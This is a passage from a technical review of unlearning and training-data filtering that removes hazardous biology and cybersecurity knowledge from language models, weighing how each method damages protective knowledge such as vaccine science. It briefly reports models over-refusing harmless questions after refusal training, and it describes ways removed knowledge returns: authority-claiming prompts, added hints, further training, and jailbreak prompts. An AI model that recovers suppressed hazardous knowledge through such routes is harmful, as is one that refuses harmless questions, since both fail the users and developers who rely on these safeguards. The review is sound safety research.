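where freq(*n*) is how often the prompt names *n*, and hops(*n*) is the number of links from *n* to the nearest anchor. A prompt that names an anchor once and a minor character two links away once scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

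Shah and colleagues compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue the forget texts with generic phrases. The other method is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's score and the model's recall, and what happened when the researchers rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question.

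| | Correlation with recall | Recall after raising the score | Recall after lowering the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | | |
| WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Well-connected facts were easier to recall than others before unlearning and after WHP, but harder after gradient ascent. This reversal appeared for every model in both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the answer but leaves the connections that lead to it intact. Gradient ascent, they suggest, damages the parameters that many forget texts share, and does so again with each text, so it harms the best-connected facts most.

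Under gradient ascent, the model was also more likely to give invented or incoherent answers to well-connected prompts. If neighbouring knowledge behaves the same way, central facts, such as how vaccines work, could be most at risk. However, Shah and colleagues tested only facts they meant to remove.

The rewriting test has a possible confound. The edits meant to raise a score replaced vague words with names, such as the title of a bill in place of "the legislation", and a name is also a hint. The hint could explain the gain under WHP, but it can't easily explain why the same kind of edit lowered recall under gradient ascent.

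Another of their results fits the theory badly. Prompts that claimed some authority, for instance by addressing the model as a records official, had the highest average scores. After gradient ascent, recall was 5 to 17 points higher for these prompts than for plain questions in all eight combinations of model and subject, although the theory implies it should have been lower.

Even so, the scores help predict which prompts will still produce the fact. Given a prompt's wording and connections, the model's size and the unlearning method, the best of three simple predictors ranked a prompt that still produced the fact above one that did not about 83% of the time.

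### Is the damage unavoidable?

If two facts overlap in a model, a better method might still separate them, or no method might be able to. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue for a hard limit in image generators, where a developer might remove "horse" and hope to keep "donkey". Let κ be the share of the horse's region of activations that other concepts also occupy. Let ε be the highest chance that any prompt still produces a horse, and γ the average distance that unlearning moves the activations of the other concepts. Their theorem is

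$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where *L* limits how quickly the picture can change as the activations move. If there is any overlap at all, perfect removal must disturb something else, and doubling the overlap doubles the minimum disturbance.

None of the 13 methods tested on five concepts averaged both above 90% on removing the target and above 80% on preserving its neighbours. STEREO, one of the most thorough at removal, scored 32% on preserving the neighbours of "castle", which had an estimated overlap of 0.27. For "dog", with an overlap of 0.89, it scored 2%.

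The experimental evidence that current methods face a trade-off is stronger than the theoretical case that every method must. The theorem assumes that any successful method moves the activations at the chosen layer by some minimum amount, but a method that acted only on later layers might not move them at all. The argument also treats the share of horse activations that overlap with those of other concepts as the minimum share of all other prompts affected. These shares can differ, because most of the horse's region may overlap with the donkey's even though few prompts are about donkeys. Finally, γ measures movement in the activations, which may or may not ruin the picture.

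The overlap also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues estimated it at 0.27 for "castle" in one image generator and 0.72 in another. Wybitul and colleagues lowered the overlap between biology and other subjects by training differently. A limit found in one model therefore need not apply to others, unless one fact contains the other, as when a safety warning names the hazard.

Developers working with an existing model need to know how much they can remove before damage starts. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition they can use to check in advance whether any single update step can achieve the required forgetting without harming the retain set. Such a step is less likely to exist when more forgetting is required. The condition is local, so it doesn't show whether many small steps would avoid the damage.

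Methods that shield harmless knowledge look for such routes by moving along directions that the retain texts hardly use. In the two-dimensional example, an update that doesn't affect the harmless text exists at every angle except zero, but the smaller the angle, the less that update weakens the hazardous knowledge.

None of these experiments shows how entangled vaccine science is with dangerous virology in a large current model. The cleanest one used models about thirty times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in other unlearning experiments. It also separated all of biology from the rest of Wikipedia, a much coarser division than the one between a hazard and its treatment. A larger model might have room to store vaccine science and dangerous virology more separately, or it might learn more of the connections between them. A researcher could test this by measuring the overlap between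 a forget set and each question in a protect set before unlearning, predicting which questions the model will no longer answer correctly, and then checking those predictions.

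## Methods that shield harmless knowledge during removal

Most unlearning methods damage some harmless knowledge and try to repair it by training on a retain set. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* argues that avoiding the damage is better. Developers have spent millions of dollars getting the parameters right, so repairs are expensive, and a retain set won't reveal everything that broke. The simplest method it describes changes a parameter only when the gradients for forgetting and retaining have the same sign.

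Other methods apply the restriction to activations, limiting which parts of an activation an update can act on. RA² instead changes where unlearning moves hazardous activations.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, step by step

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Niccolò Ronchetti finds the directions a model uses for harmless questions and keeps the unlearning update out of them. It works like this:

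1. Run the harmless questions through the model. In each layer that unlearning will change, record the activation *h* for every token as it enters the attention output matrix, which combines what the attention heads have gathered.
2. Average the products *hhᵀ* over all *N* tokens. The resulting matrix *K* records how strongly the activations point in each direction.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to *K*. This finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the activations' squared length lies along each.
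4. Keep the top *r* directions, enough to account for 95% of the squared length.
5. Remove those directions from each activation before the unlearning update acts on it.

In symbols, with the top *r* directions as the columns of *V<sub>r</sub>*, the layer's matrix as *W* and the update as Δ*W*:

$$K=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}h_nh_n^\top,\qquad P_\perp=I-V_rV_r^\top,\qquad W'=W+\Delta W\,P_\perp$$

If an activation lies entirely in the protected directions, *P*<sub>⊥</sub>*h* is zero and the layer treats it exactly as before.

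Suppose activations have only two numbers, the layer has one output, and all the harmless questions point along *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Then

$$P_\perp=I-vv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

An update of (−1, 0.5) becomes (−0.6, 0.8) after the projection. The table shows how much each version changes the layer's output.

| Activation | Change without the shield | Change with the shield |
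|---|---|---|
| Harmless, like the examples: (4, 3) | −2.5 | 0 |
| Hazardous: (5, 0) | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless, unlike the examples: (0, 5) | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The shield fully protects the first activation and weakens the attack on the second. It increases the damage to the third because the part of the update it removed had been partly cancelling the rest.

Ronchetti produces the update in two ways. Projected LoRA trains a small set of added weights by gradient ascent on 800 passages from WMDP's computer security forget set, with a cap on the loss. Closed-Form Weight Surgery, which involves no training, finds the main directions of the hazardous passages and subtracts the part of them that lies outside the protected directions.

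To build the shield, Ronchetti used 2,076 of the harmless questions that GPT-5 wrote for ConceptGuard, and he kept another 519 for testing. The questions match the hazardous subject only loosely, although he describes them as matched. Only about 12% of Kale and Harris's ConceptGuard pairs are labeled "cybersecurity", and many others cover subjects such as disinformation.

### What the shield preserved

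The table shows four small open-weight models before and after Projected LoRA. The last two columns give the share of ConceptGuard's test questions that each model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% | 100% → 100% |
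| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% | 99.6% → 99.8% |

The last column, which Ronchetti calls "boundary accuracy", measures whether a model answers harmless questions, not whether its answers are right. A model that gave confident, wrong advice about securing a home network would get a perfect score. Granite kept only 27% of its above-chance score on MMLU, close to the 23% it kept on hazardous computer security, yet it still answered nearly every harmless question.

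On the other three models, the update removed almost no hazardous knowledge, so there was little damage to prevent. Qwen kept 95% of its above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber, and the main change was that it became more likely to refuse. Ronchetti acknowledges this and suggests that gradient ascent made the hazardous text less likely, which made refusals the model already tended to give more likely. SmolLM3, which almost never refused before the update, did not begin refusing after it.

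The weight surgery involves the same trade-off, lowering Granite's WMDP-Cyber score to 31.5% but also its MMLU score to 41.1%. Protecting 99% of the squared length instead of 95% raised Granite's MMLU score after Projected LoRA to 43.3%, but it also raised its score on hazardous knowledge to 33.3%.

The shield's own effect has to be measured against the same training without a shield. Ronchetti ran this control only on Qwen, where the unshielded model answered the same share of harmless questions as the shielded one. He gives no MMLU score for the unshielded model. He also didn't test RMU or NPO, so his results can't show that the shield preserves more knowledge than existing methods do.

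There is one indirect hint that shielding preserves some harmless knowledge. When Ronchetti put a harmless question and answer before each harmful request, the shielded model complied 15.8% of the time, up from 1.5% without the example. The unshielded model's rate fell from 4.2% to zero. He thinks the unshielded training had disrupted the model's handling of the harmless example. He may be right, but a direct test would put the same example before a harmless question and check the answer.

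A test of relearning is even less informative, because unlearning had lowered the shielded model's score on WMDP-Cyber by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, which left little to restore. Training on more hazardous text quickly restored the unshielded model's score but not the shielded model's.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

A developer can also look for general knowledge in the forget texts themselves. Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, such as forgetting the fact or forgetting what "capital" means. They compared the update that removes this fact with the one that would remove "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and found that the first would weaken the Spanish fact 84%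 as strongly as the French one. Facts about salt or Mozart were mostly affected about 10% as strongly or less.

For each token, the update to a layer's matrix is the product of two lists of numbers: the activation *a* entering the layer and the gradient *g* arriving from its output. Most of *a* is the same for France and Spain, so most of the update affects both. CIR removes the shared part first:

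1. Run the forget texts through the model and record *a* and *g* at each layer that unlearning will change.
2. Find the mean activation and the 24 main directions in which activations vary around it. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 directions.
3. On the next pass through the texts, remove the mean and those directions from every *a* and *g*.
4. Multiply what is left to get the update, and apply it.
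5. Recompute the directions after each pass, because they drift as the model changes.

For activations, with *m* as the mean scaled to length 1 and *p<sub>i</sub>* as the main directions:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

CIR is based on the assumption that whatever many forget texts have in common is too general to be hazardous. If understanding every text in a set about viruses requires knowing what a cell is, CIR should leave that knowledge alone. This step requires no harmless examples, although Sondej and Yang also trained on a retain set of ordinary web pages about biology or computing.

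The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with selected WMDP facts, each stated in three short sentences. They stopped unlearning when the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, then tried to restore the facts by training the model on other facts from the same field. After this attack, the remaining drop in accuracy was 80 times as large as under Circuit Breakers for hazardous biology and 30 times as large for computer security. Circuit Breakers is an older method that also changes internal activations. The conference abstract gives ratios of 30 for biology and 6 for computer security. These ratios are unstable because the drop under Circuit Breakers, by which they divide, is close to zero.

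The claim that CIR does 30 times less damage to general performance mostly reflects the stopping rules. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when WikiText loss had risen by 0.1%, but let the older methods raise it by 3% because they achieved almost no unlearning within the lower limit. CIR's ability to unlearn within that limit is still a real advantage, but the limit applies to average loss on general text. If one word in a thousand on WikiText is about viruses, a model's loss on those words could double while its average loss rose by only 0.1%. Sondej and Yang report no score for harmless biology or for any protective knowledge.

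Sondej and Yang's results give even developers who care only about hazards a reason to avoid collateral loss. In 50 runs, the attack generally reversed only the unlearning that came after the 0.1% limit. Their explanation is that an update which breaks general knowledge hides the hazardous fact without removing it, so training on almost any text from the same field repairs the general knowledge and brings the fact back.

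CIR would probably spare the model's knowledge of what bleach is but remove the fact that it reacts with ammonia, because that fact is the specific part of the bleach warning. One of the forget sentences that Sondej and Yang print is itself a warning that a kind of laboratory work risks re-creating dangerous pathogens. A method that removes such a sentence more precisely is more certain to remove the warning too.

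### CRISP and the vaccine feature

A direction found by singular value decomposition usually has no obvious meaning, so a person can't easily check what it protects. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses directions that people can inspect. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a long list. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as mosquitoes or legal citations.

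CRISP picks the features to suppress by comparing WMDP's forget and retain texts. For each feature, it counts the tokens on which the feature is active in each set, and keeps those with the largest differences. Of these, it selects the ones whose total activation on the forget texts is at least three times that on the retain texts:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\sum_{t\in D_f}a_i(t)}{\sum_{t\in D_r}a_i(t)+\epsilon}\ \ge\ 3$$

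Here *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the activation of feature *i* on token *t*, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CRISP then trains a small set of added weights to lower the selected features' activations on the forget texts while keeping activations on the retain texts close to the original model's. A third loss also keeps activations close to the original's on 20 short harmless explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4, to keep the model fluent.

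The published tables mark a vaccine feature in Gemma-2-2B for suppression (feature 1814 in layer 14, in the "Target" group). The words most strongly associated with it are forms of "vaccine", and its description is "Terms related to vaccines and immunization". Ashuach and colleagues group it with "biological threat vectors". Other target features concern immune responses, outbreak tracking, and humanitarian efforts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

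This probably happened because the selection rule measures association with the forget texts rather than danger. Virology papers mention vaccines far more often than general biology papers do, especially since WMDP's retain set left out papers that matched keywords from the hazardous questions. The rule therefore treats a word like "vaccine" much like the name of a dangerous virus.

This doesn't show that the model forgot how vaccines work. The feature descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, and can be misleading. Ashuach and colleagues found that a feature described as about flowers was also active on texts about viruses copying themselves. Also, CRISP suppresses features only on the forget texts, and one of Claude's 20 explanations is about how vaccines train the immune system. But none of these texts contains a parent's question about a measles jab, and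 the training doesn't determine whether the model will treat such a question like the forget texts or like Claude's explanations.

The tests can't settle this. For biology, Ashuach and colleagues chose settings using half of MMLU's school and college biology questions and calculated the final scores on the other half. The table gives those scores, with retention in brackets.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology |
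|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, original** | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| CRISP | 30.9% (14%) | 74.1% (95%) |
| RMU | 34.5% (22%) | 67.8% (83%) |
| ELM | 41.4% (38%) | 62.2% (72%) |
| **Gemma-2-2B, original** | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| CRISP | 29.7% (15%) | 54.5% (97%) |
| RMU | 27.8% (9%) | 48.8% (79%) |
| ELM | 27.8% (9%) | 40.5% (51%) |

CRISP clearly did better than the other two methods at keeping ordinary biology knowledge. But these exam subjects are not a sensitive test of knowledge close to the hazard, and Ashuach and colleagues had no multiple-choice questions closer to it, like those Diamant and colleagues later added to WMDP. For computer security, Ashuach and colleagues tested school and college computer science, which is an even weaker test of knowledge about defending against attacks.

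The models also continued 100 phrases in each field, some of which call for protective knowledge, such as one about how antiviral medicines work. Claude rated the continuations for fluency and for whether they mentioned the right concept, but not for whether they were true. Llama's fluency score fell from 1.24 out of 2 to 0.77 under CRISP and to 0.56 under RMU.

CRISP lets people review the list of features before training, an advantage that the scores don't capture. A vaccine specialist, for example, could remove feature 1814 from the list. That might leave some hazardous knowledge in place, since the feature may also be active on dangerous virology, but comparing models trained with and without the feature on the list would measure how much. Ashuach and colleagues select the features automatically and report no such comparison.

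### Freezing the useful neurons

*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser shield. It scores a model's neurons on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The score multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the model's loss depends on that weight. The method freezes the top-scoring 80% of neurons in the layers it trains, then updates the rest by gradient ascent on answers to harmful requests.

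Average accuracy on five tests of language and common sense barely fell, from 57.54% to 57.51% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 61.24% to 61.18% on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of one common attack for bypassing refusals fell from 11.5% to 4.2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The scoring may have contributed little to this result. When Li, Shi and colleagues froze randomly chosen neurons instead, average accuracy was 57.42%, compared with 57.85% for scored neurons in the same experiment. The difference is less than half a point, though they call the loss from random selection considerable. Either the choice of neurons hardly matters or the five tests can't detect the difference. None of the tests covers first aid, medicine or computer security.

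### A shield covers only what its examples represent

All four methods use some collection of text to decide what counts as harmless or general, and then test the result on something else.

| Method | Who chose the harmless examples? | Were the test questions held out? | Was protective knowledge tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | Ronchetti took them from ConceptGuard, where GPT-5 wrote them | Yes, but they cover the same concepts | Many questions are about defence, but nobody checked the answers |
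| CIR | Nobody, for the shield itself; the retain set is ordinary web text | WikiText was not in training, but it decided when to stop | No |
| CRISP | The WMDP researchers, plus 20 explanations by Claude | Yes | A few phrases, rated for fluency and topic only |
| Constrained Knowledge Unlearning | Li, Shi and colleagues used Alpaca | Yes | No |

Ronchetti's guarantee is the strongest, but it holds only for activations that are combinations of the protected directions, so it does not cover harmless questions whose activations involve other directions. ConceptGuard leaves out biological weapons, for example, so its questions would probably protect vaccine science poorly. Ronchetti also recorded activations only while the model processed the questions, and the model may use additional directions when it generates answers.

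Ronchetti's measurements suggest that the examples were far from complete. In the middle and later layers, 10 questions needed 4.0% of the available directions to reach the 95% threshold, 100 questions needed 16.0%, and 500 needed 26.6%. A shield built from 100 questions would therefore have missed some of the directions that the next 400 used. Ronchetti takes the results as good news, because most directions remain free for unlearning.

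Including a question doesn't guarantee protection either. One question among 2,076 contributes roughly a two-thousandth of the total squared length. If a question about mixed cleaning products is the only one to use a certain direction, that direction will probably fall in the 5% that the shield leaves out. The shield protects common knowledge the most and advice about a rare poison the least, even though users are less likely to know that advice already.

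Shields can sometimes protect facts that are not among their examples, if the facts are similar enough. Sondej and Yang used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to find which rows and columns of a matrix to leave alone while removing the French fact. This cut the damage to the Spanish fact to 5% of the intended forgetting, compared with 33% when they left alone individual weights. Nobody knows how far such protection extends in medicine. A researcher could build a shield from first-aid questions about cleaning products, then test it on first aid for swallowed medicines and for snakebites to find where the protection stops. This test would hold out whole subjects, unlike Ronchetti's random split.

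If the bleach warning is among the examples and the shield fully covers its directions, the update can't remove the hazardous fact the warning contains. That is acceptable because the fact is printed on the bottle. For questions about a virus, someone would have to read each harmless one and decide whether the knowledge behind it is safe to keep.

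## Alternatives: filtering training data, listing what to keep, and training refusal

Shields, like the other methods so far, start from a trained model and a set of texts to remove. A developer could instead leave hazardous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns them. The developer could also list what the model should keep and remove everything else, or leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse hazardous questions while trying not to make it refuse harmless ones. Each alternative still requires someone to decide what to allow, and a mistake can still leave the model without protective knowledge or make it refuse to share it.

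### Building a filter from virology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without hazardous biology. The first stage of training used about 410 million web pages. A shorter second stage mixed web pages with academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions.

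The filter had two parts:

1. **A keyword list.** A language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then judged whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. After O'Brien and colleagues dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, 6,178 remained. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
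2. **A classifier.** This is a smaller language model trained to sort documents into hazardous and harmless. Its 198,184 training examples included the WMDP papers, general biology papers, and web pages that a larger model had labelled. Some of the papers also appeared rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would recognise the same material outside a journal.

The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it removed a flagged document only if the classifier also rated it as hazardous, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

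The list covers much more than hazards. A random sample of 100 terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which are all protective knowledge. The filter selects what is typical of virology papers, much as CRISP did when it picked out a vaccine feature.

On labelled test documents that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That figure would probably be lower on real training data, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. The label "hazardous" mostly meant that a paper came from WMDP's forget set, so removing a page from such a paper counted as a success even if the page described how nurses protected themselves.

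Another version of the filter gives a rough idea of how many harmless documents the keyword list removed. This version removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated some part of it as more likely hazardous than not, and it removed 0.94% of the first-stage documents. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed, or some 30 million, were probably harmless. The classifier makes mistakes too, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure its accuracy on the actual training data.

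The paper prints 12 documents that the weak filter removed, two from each of six sources. Losing the ones about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and oil prices during the pandemic hardly matters. But the 12 also include an encyclopaedia article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections, a summary of research on the causes of Crohn's disease, and an article on why the body rejects transplanted lungs.

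The classifier had checked all of these documents. It removed them because O'Brien and colleagues had set its threshold very low, at an estimated chance of about 1% that any part of a document was hazardous. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better engineering to reduce the errors. That seems plausible for the document about the basketball tournament. For an article on antibiotic resistance, someone would also have to decide that it should be kept.

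### What filtering cost in biology and elsewhere

The table compares the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data. The figures in brackets are each filtered model's above-chance score as a share of the unfiltered model's. This applies the retention formula to two separately trained models.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, all four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% (58%) | 34.0% (50%) |
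| Hazardous biology, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% (0%) | 26.8% (16%) |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% (91%) | 44.8% (99%) |
| Everyday physical common sense (two options) | 76.4% | 75.7% (97%) | 76.9% (102%) |

The first two rows differ a lot, probably because a model that sees all the options can sometimes work out the answer without knowing it. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the answer options from WMDP-Bio, and they got 50–55% right. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. The first row leaves out the 405 questions that all three models could guess, but the remaining questions may still contain some clues. Earlier experiments that used the full WMDP-Bio test therefore probably counted some skill at guessing as hazardous knowledge.

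To measure how much filtering harmed harmless knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into 53 subjects outside biology and a second group of school and college biology. They plot the biology scores separately, but their conclusion that filtering caused "no apparent net degradation" covers only abilities outside biology.

Both groups leave out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. This gives a clean measure of unrelated knowledge, but it omits the subject that most needed checking, since Zephyr-7B lost nearly everything in virology after RMU. The MMLU scores in the table do include virology, as one of 57 subjects.

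The tests also did not cover protective knowledge, such as how to diagnose an infection or handle a sample safely. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Their models were fairly weak, scoring only 44.9% on MMLU before any filtering, and a stronger model would have more specialised knowledge to lose.

### Knowledge the model never had

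With many unlearning methods, a few hints or a little more training bring the knowledge back, but filtering is much harder to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP papers, the filtered models regained much less hazardous knowledge than models treated with Circuit Breakers. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

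If filtering removes the article on combining antibiotics along with the hazardous papers, the model has no suppressed protective knowledge for a developer to restore, and would have to learn it from new text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but starting again after a mistake means repeating the whole run. One of these small models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips.

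A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered hazardous questions about it well, while models with Circuit Breakers often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues count the filtered models' ability to use such information as a weakness of filtering for open-weight models. For models behind an API, they suggest a provider could let trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge.

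A filtered model could probably also use protective knowledge supplied in its prompt, such as a poison centre's own handbook. A model with Circuit Breakers might not be able to if the handbook resembles the texts it was trained to suppress. Nobody has tested this, and the instructions for writing the questions about abstracts excluded biodefence as a subject.

Some protective facts would also survive filtering because they are common. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a few training documents. The warning against mixing bleach and ammonia is on many web pages, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them to remove it. Advice about a rare poison may be on only a few pages, which would make it easier to filter out.

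### Finer and coarser filters

A filter that removes whole documents has the same problem as WMDP's forget set, which includes an entire paper if one passage is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They argue that models can learn from short passages, so a document filter must discard a lot of harmless text to catch every hazardous passage.

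A token filter could separate the two pages of the hospital paper, but it couldn't do much for the bleach warning.

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep biology. Because medicine is itself protective knowledge, their experiment also shows, unintentionally, how filtering affects such knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites their finding that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. If this holds at larger sizes, building a bigger model won't make up for a protective subject that a filter has removed by mistake.

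Developers of biological models have filtered much more broadly. The same study of protein models reports that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The study also cites evidence that filtering leaves performance largely intact outside the filtered areas. But that does little to help vaccine designers, who work on viral proteins.

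O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers of general-purpose models had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they evaluated the result. Without such details, outsiders cannot estimate how much harmless science was lost.

### Listing what to keep

A filter needs examples of what to remove. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, need only examples of what to keep. Their method makes a trained model forget everything else:

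1. The model writes text of its own, which serves as a sample of what it knows.
2. Training pushes its predictions on this text towards a uniform distribution, in which every possible next word is equally likely.
3. At the same time, ordinary training on a retain set preserves the chosen field. The researchers tried 52,000 medical instructions with answers, and separately a collection of maths problems.
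4. When someone uses the finished model, a check measures how close its predictions are to uniform. If they are close enough, the user gets a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

With *D<sub>r</sub>* for the retain set and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for the probability that the model gives a text *x*, the objective is

$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

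The first term resembles gradient ascent, but it has a lower bound because the model itself generates the text. Suppose the model knew only four words and predicted them with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The first term would be −0.94 for a one-word text. If each word had a probability of 25%, the term would be −1.39, its minimum.

Sasaki and colleagues tested four small models. The table shows the versions that kept medicine. "Medical exams" is the average of four multiple-choice tests, and "jailbreaks" is how often prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded on one of two test sets.

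| Model | Medical exams | Jailbreaks | MMLU | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7% → 36.1% | 52.5% → 0.0% | 31.3% → 24.9% | 13.1% → 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9% → 44.7% | 18.1% → 0.1% | 39.3% → 29.8% | 18.5% → 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.9% → 35.4% | 14.2% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 24.0% | 42.7% → 1.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.6% → 47.5% | 29.2% → 0.3% | 44.2% → 23.1% | 71.3% → 0.4% |

OLMo-2-7B retained its knowledge of medicine, the field listed to keep, well. Its score on the medical exams fell by three points, mostly because of the medical training, since the same training without any unlearning gave 48.0%. On 1,000 questions from real patients, GPT-5 rated the model's answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.64 for the original model, and 2.65 for usefulness, compared with 3.08. The medical training alone also caused the fall in usefulness.

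### Protective knowledge that nobody listed

The losses outside medicine were severe. Three of the four models fell to chance on MMLU, and all four could do almost no school arithmetic. Arithmetic may matter even in a medical assistant, because a child's dose often depends on body weight. On the test of everyday physical common sense, OLMo-2-7B kept about half of its above-chance score.

Some unlisted knowledge survived because it resembled what was on the list. Sasaki and colleagues found that many of the general questions the model had not forgotten were about health, care and biology. By contrast, the model's internal activations on harmful requests were far from those on medical text, so it reliably forgot the requests.

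Whether the model still gives household safety advice would then depend on how medical the question sounds. "My eyes sting after cleaning the bathroom" is close to a patient's question, so the model would probably keep the advice on treatment. "Can I keep pool chemicals next to the paint?" sounds like a question about garage storage. The model would therefore lose more advice on prevention than on treatment, and it would probably lose all advice on spotting a fake parcel message. Where advice is lost, the user would at least usually get a refusal.

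Listing a whole field as knowledge to keep also preserves the hazardous knowledge within it. For instance, a model with good medical knowledge may know what dose of a medicine is fatal. Sasaki and colleagues measured harm with general collections of harmful questions rather than WMDP, so their near-perfect defence is weak evidence of how their method handles dangerous medical knowledge.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a new model on the listed knowledge alone, but the model failed to learn even basic language and scored near zero. A medical assistant needs a great deal of knowledge that nobody would think to put on a medical list.

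The forgetting was also easy to reverse. After further training on just 400 general instructions, harmful requests succeeded about 40% of the time. Some unlisted protective knowledge might come back the same way. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method for specialised models that nobody will train further, but not for general assistants, which would need a list of nearly everything harmless.

### Keeping the knowledge and marking it

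Refusal training has the opposite weakness, because the knowledge stays but the refusals can spread. ConceptGuard's refusal-trained reference model, for example, seems to have refused some harmless questions about dual-use concepts. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it is withholding. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains it on both:

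1. They give every sentence in a sample of WMDP's biology forget papers a hazard score and put a special marker in front of the high-scoring ones, about 40% of the total. The model then continues ordinary training on these papers and on Wikipedia articles.
2. They write 2,000 questions from the papers and train the model to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes first.
3. They also train it to refuse 500 of the same questions when there is no marker. Ordinary questions and conversations make up the rest of the data.
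4. When the public uses the model, the marker is absent, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

Lee and colleagues based the hazard score on two lists of words, one typical of laboratory manipulation and the other typical of clinical medicine, such as "patient" and "diagnosis". A sentence scores high if its meaning is closer to sentences that contain the laboratory words than to sentences that contain the clinical ones. This separates hazardous from harmless text sentence by sentence, and should class most clinical advice as harmless.

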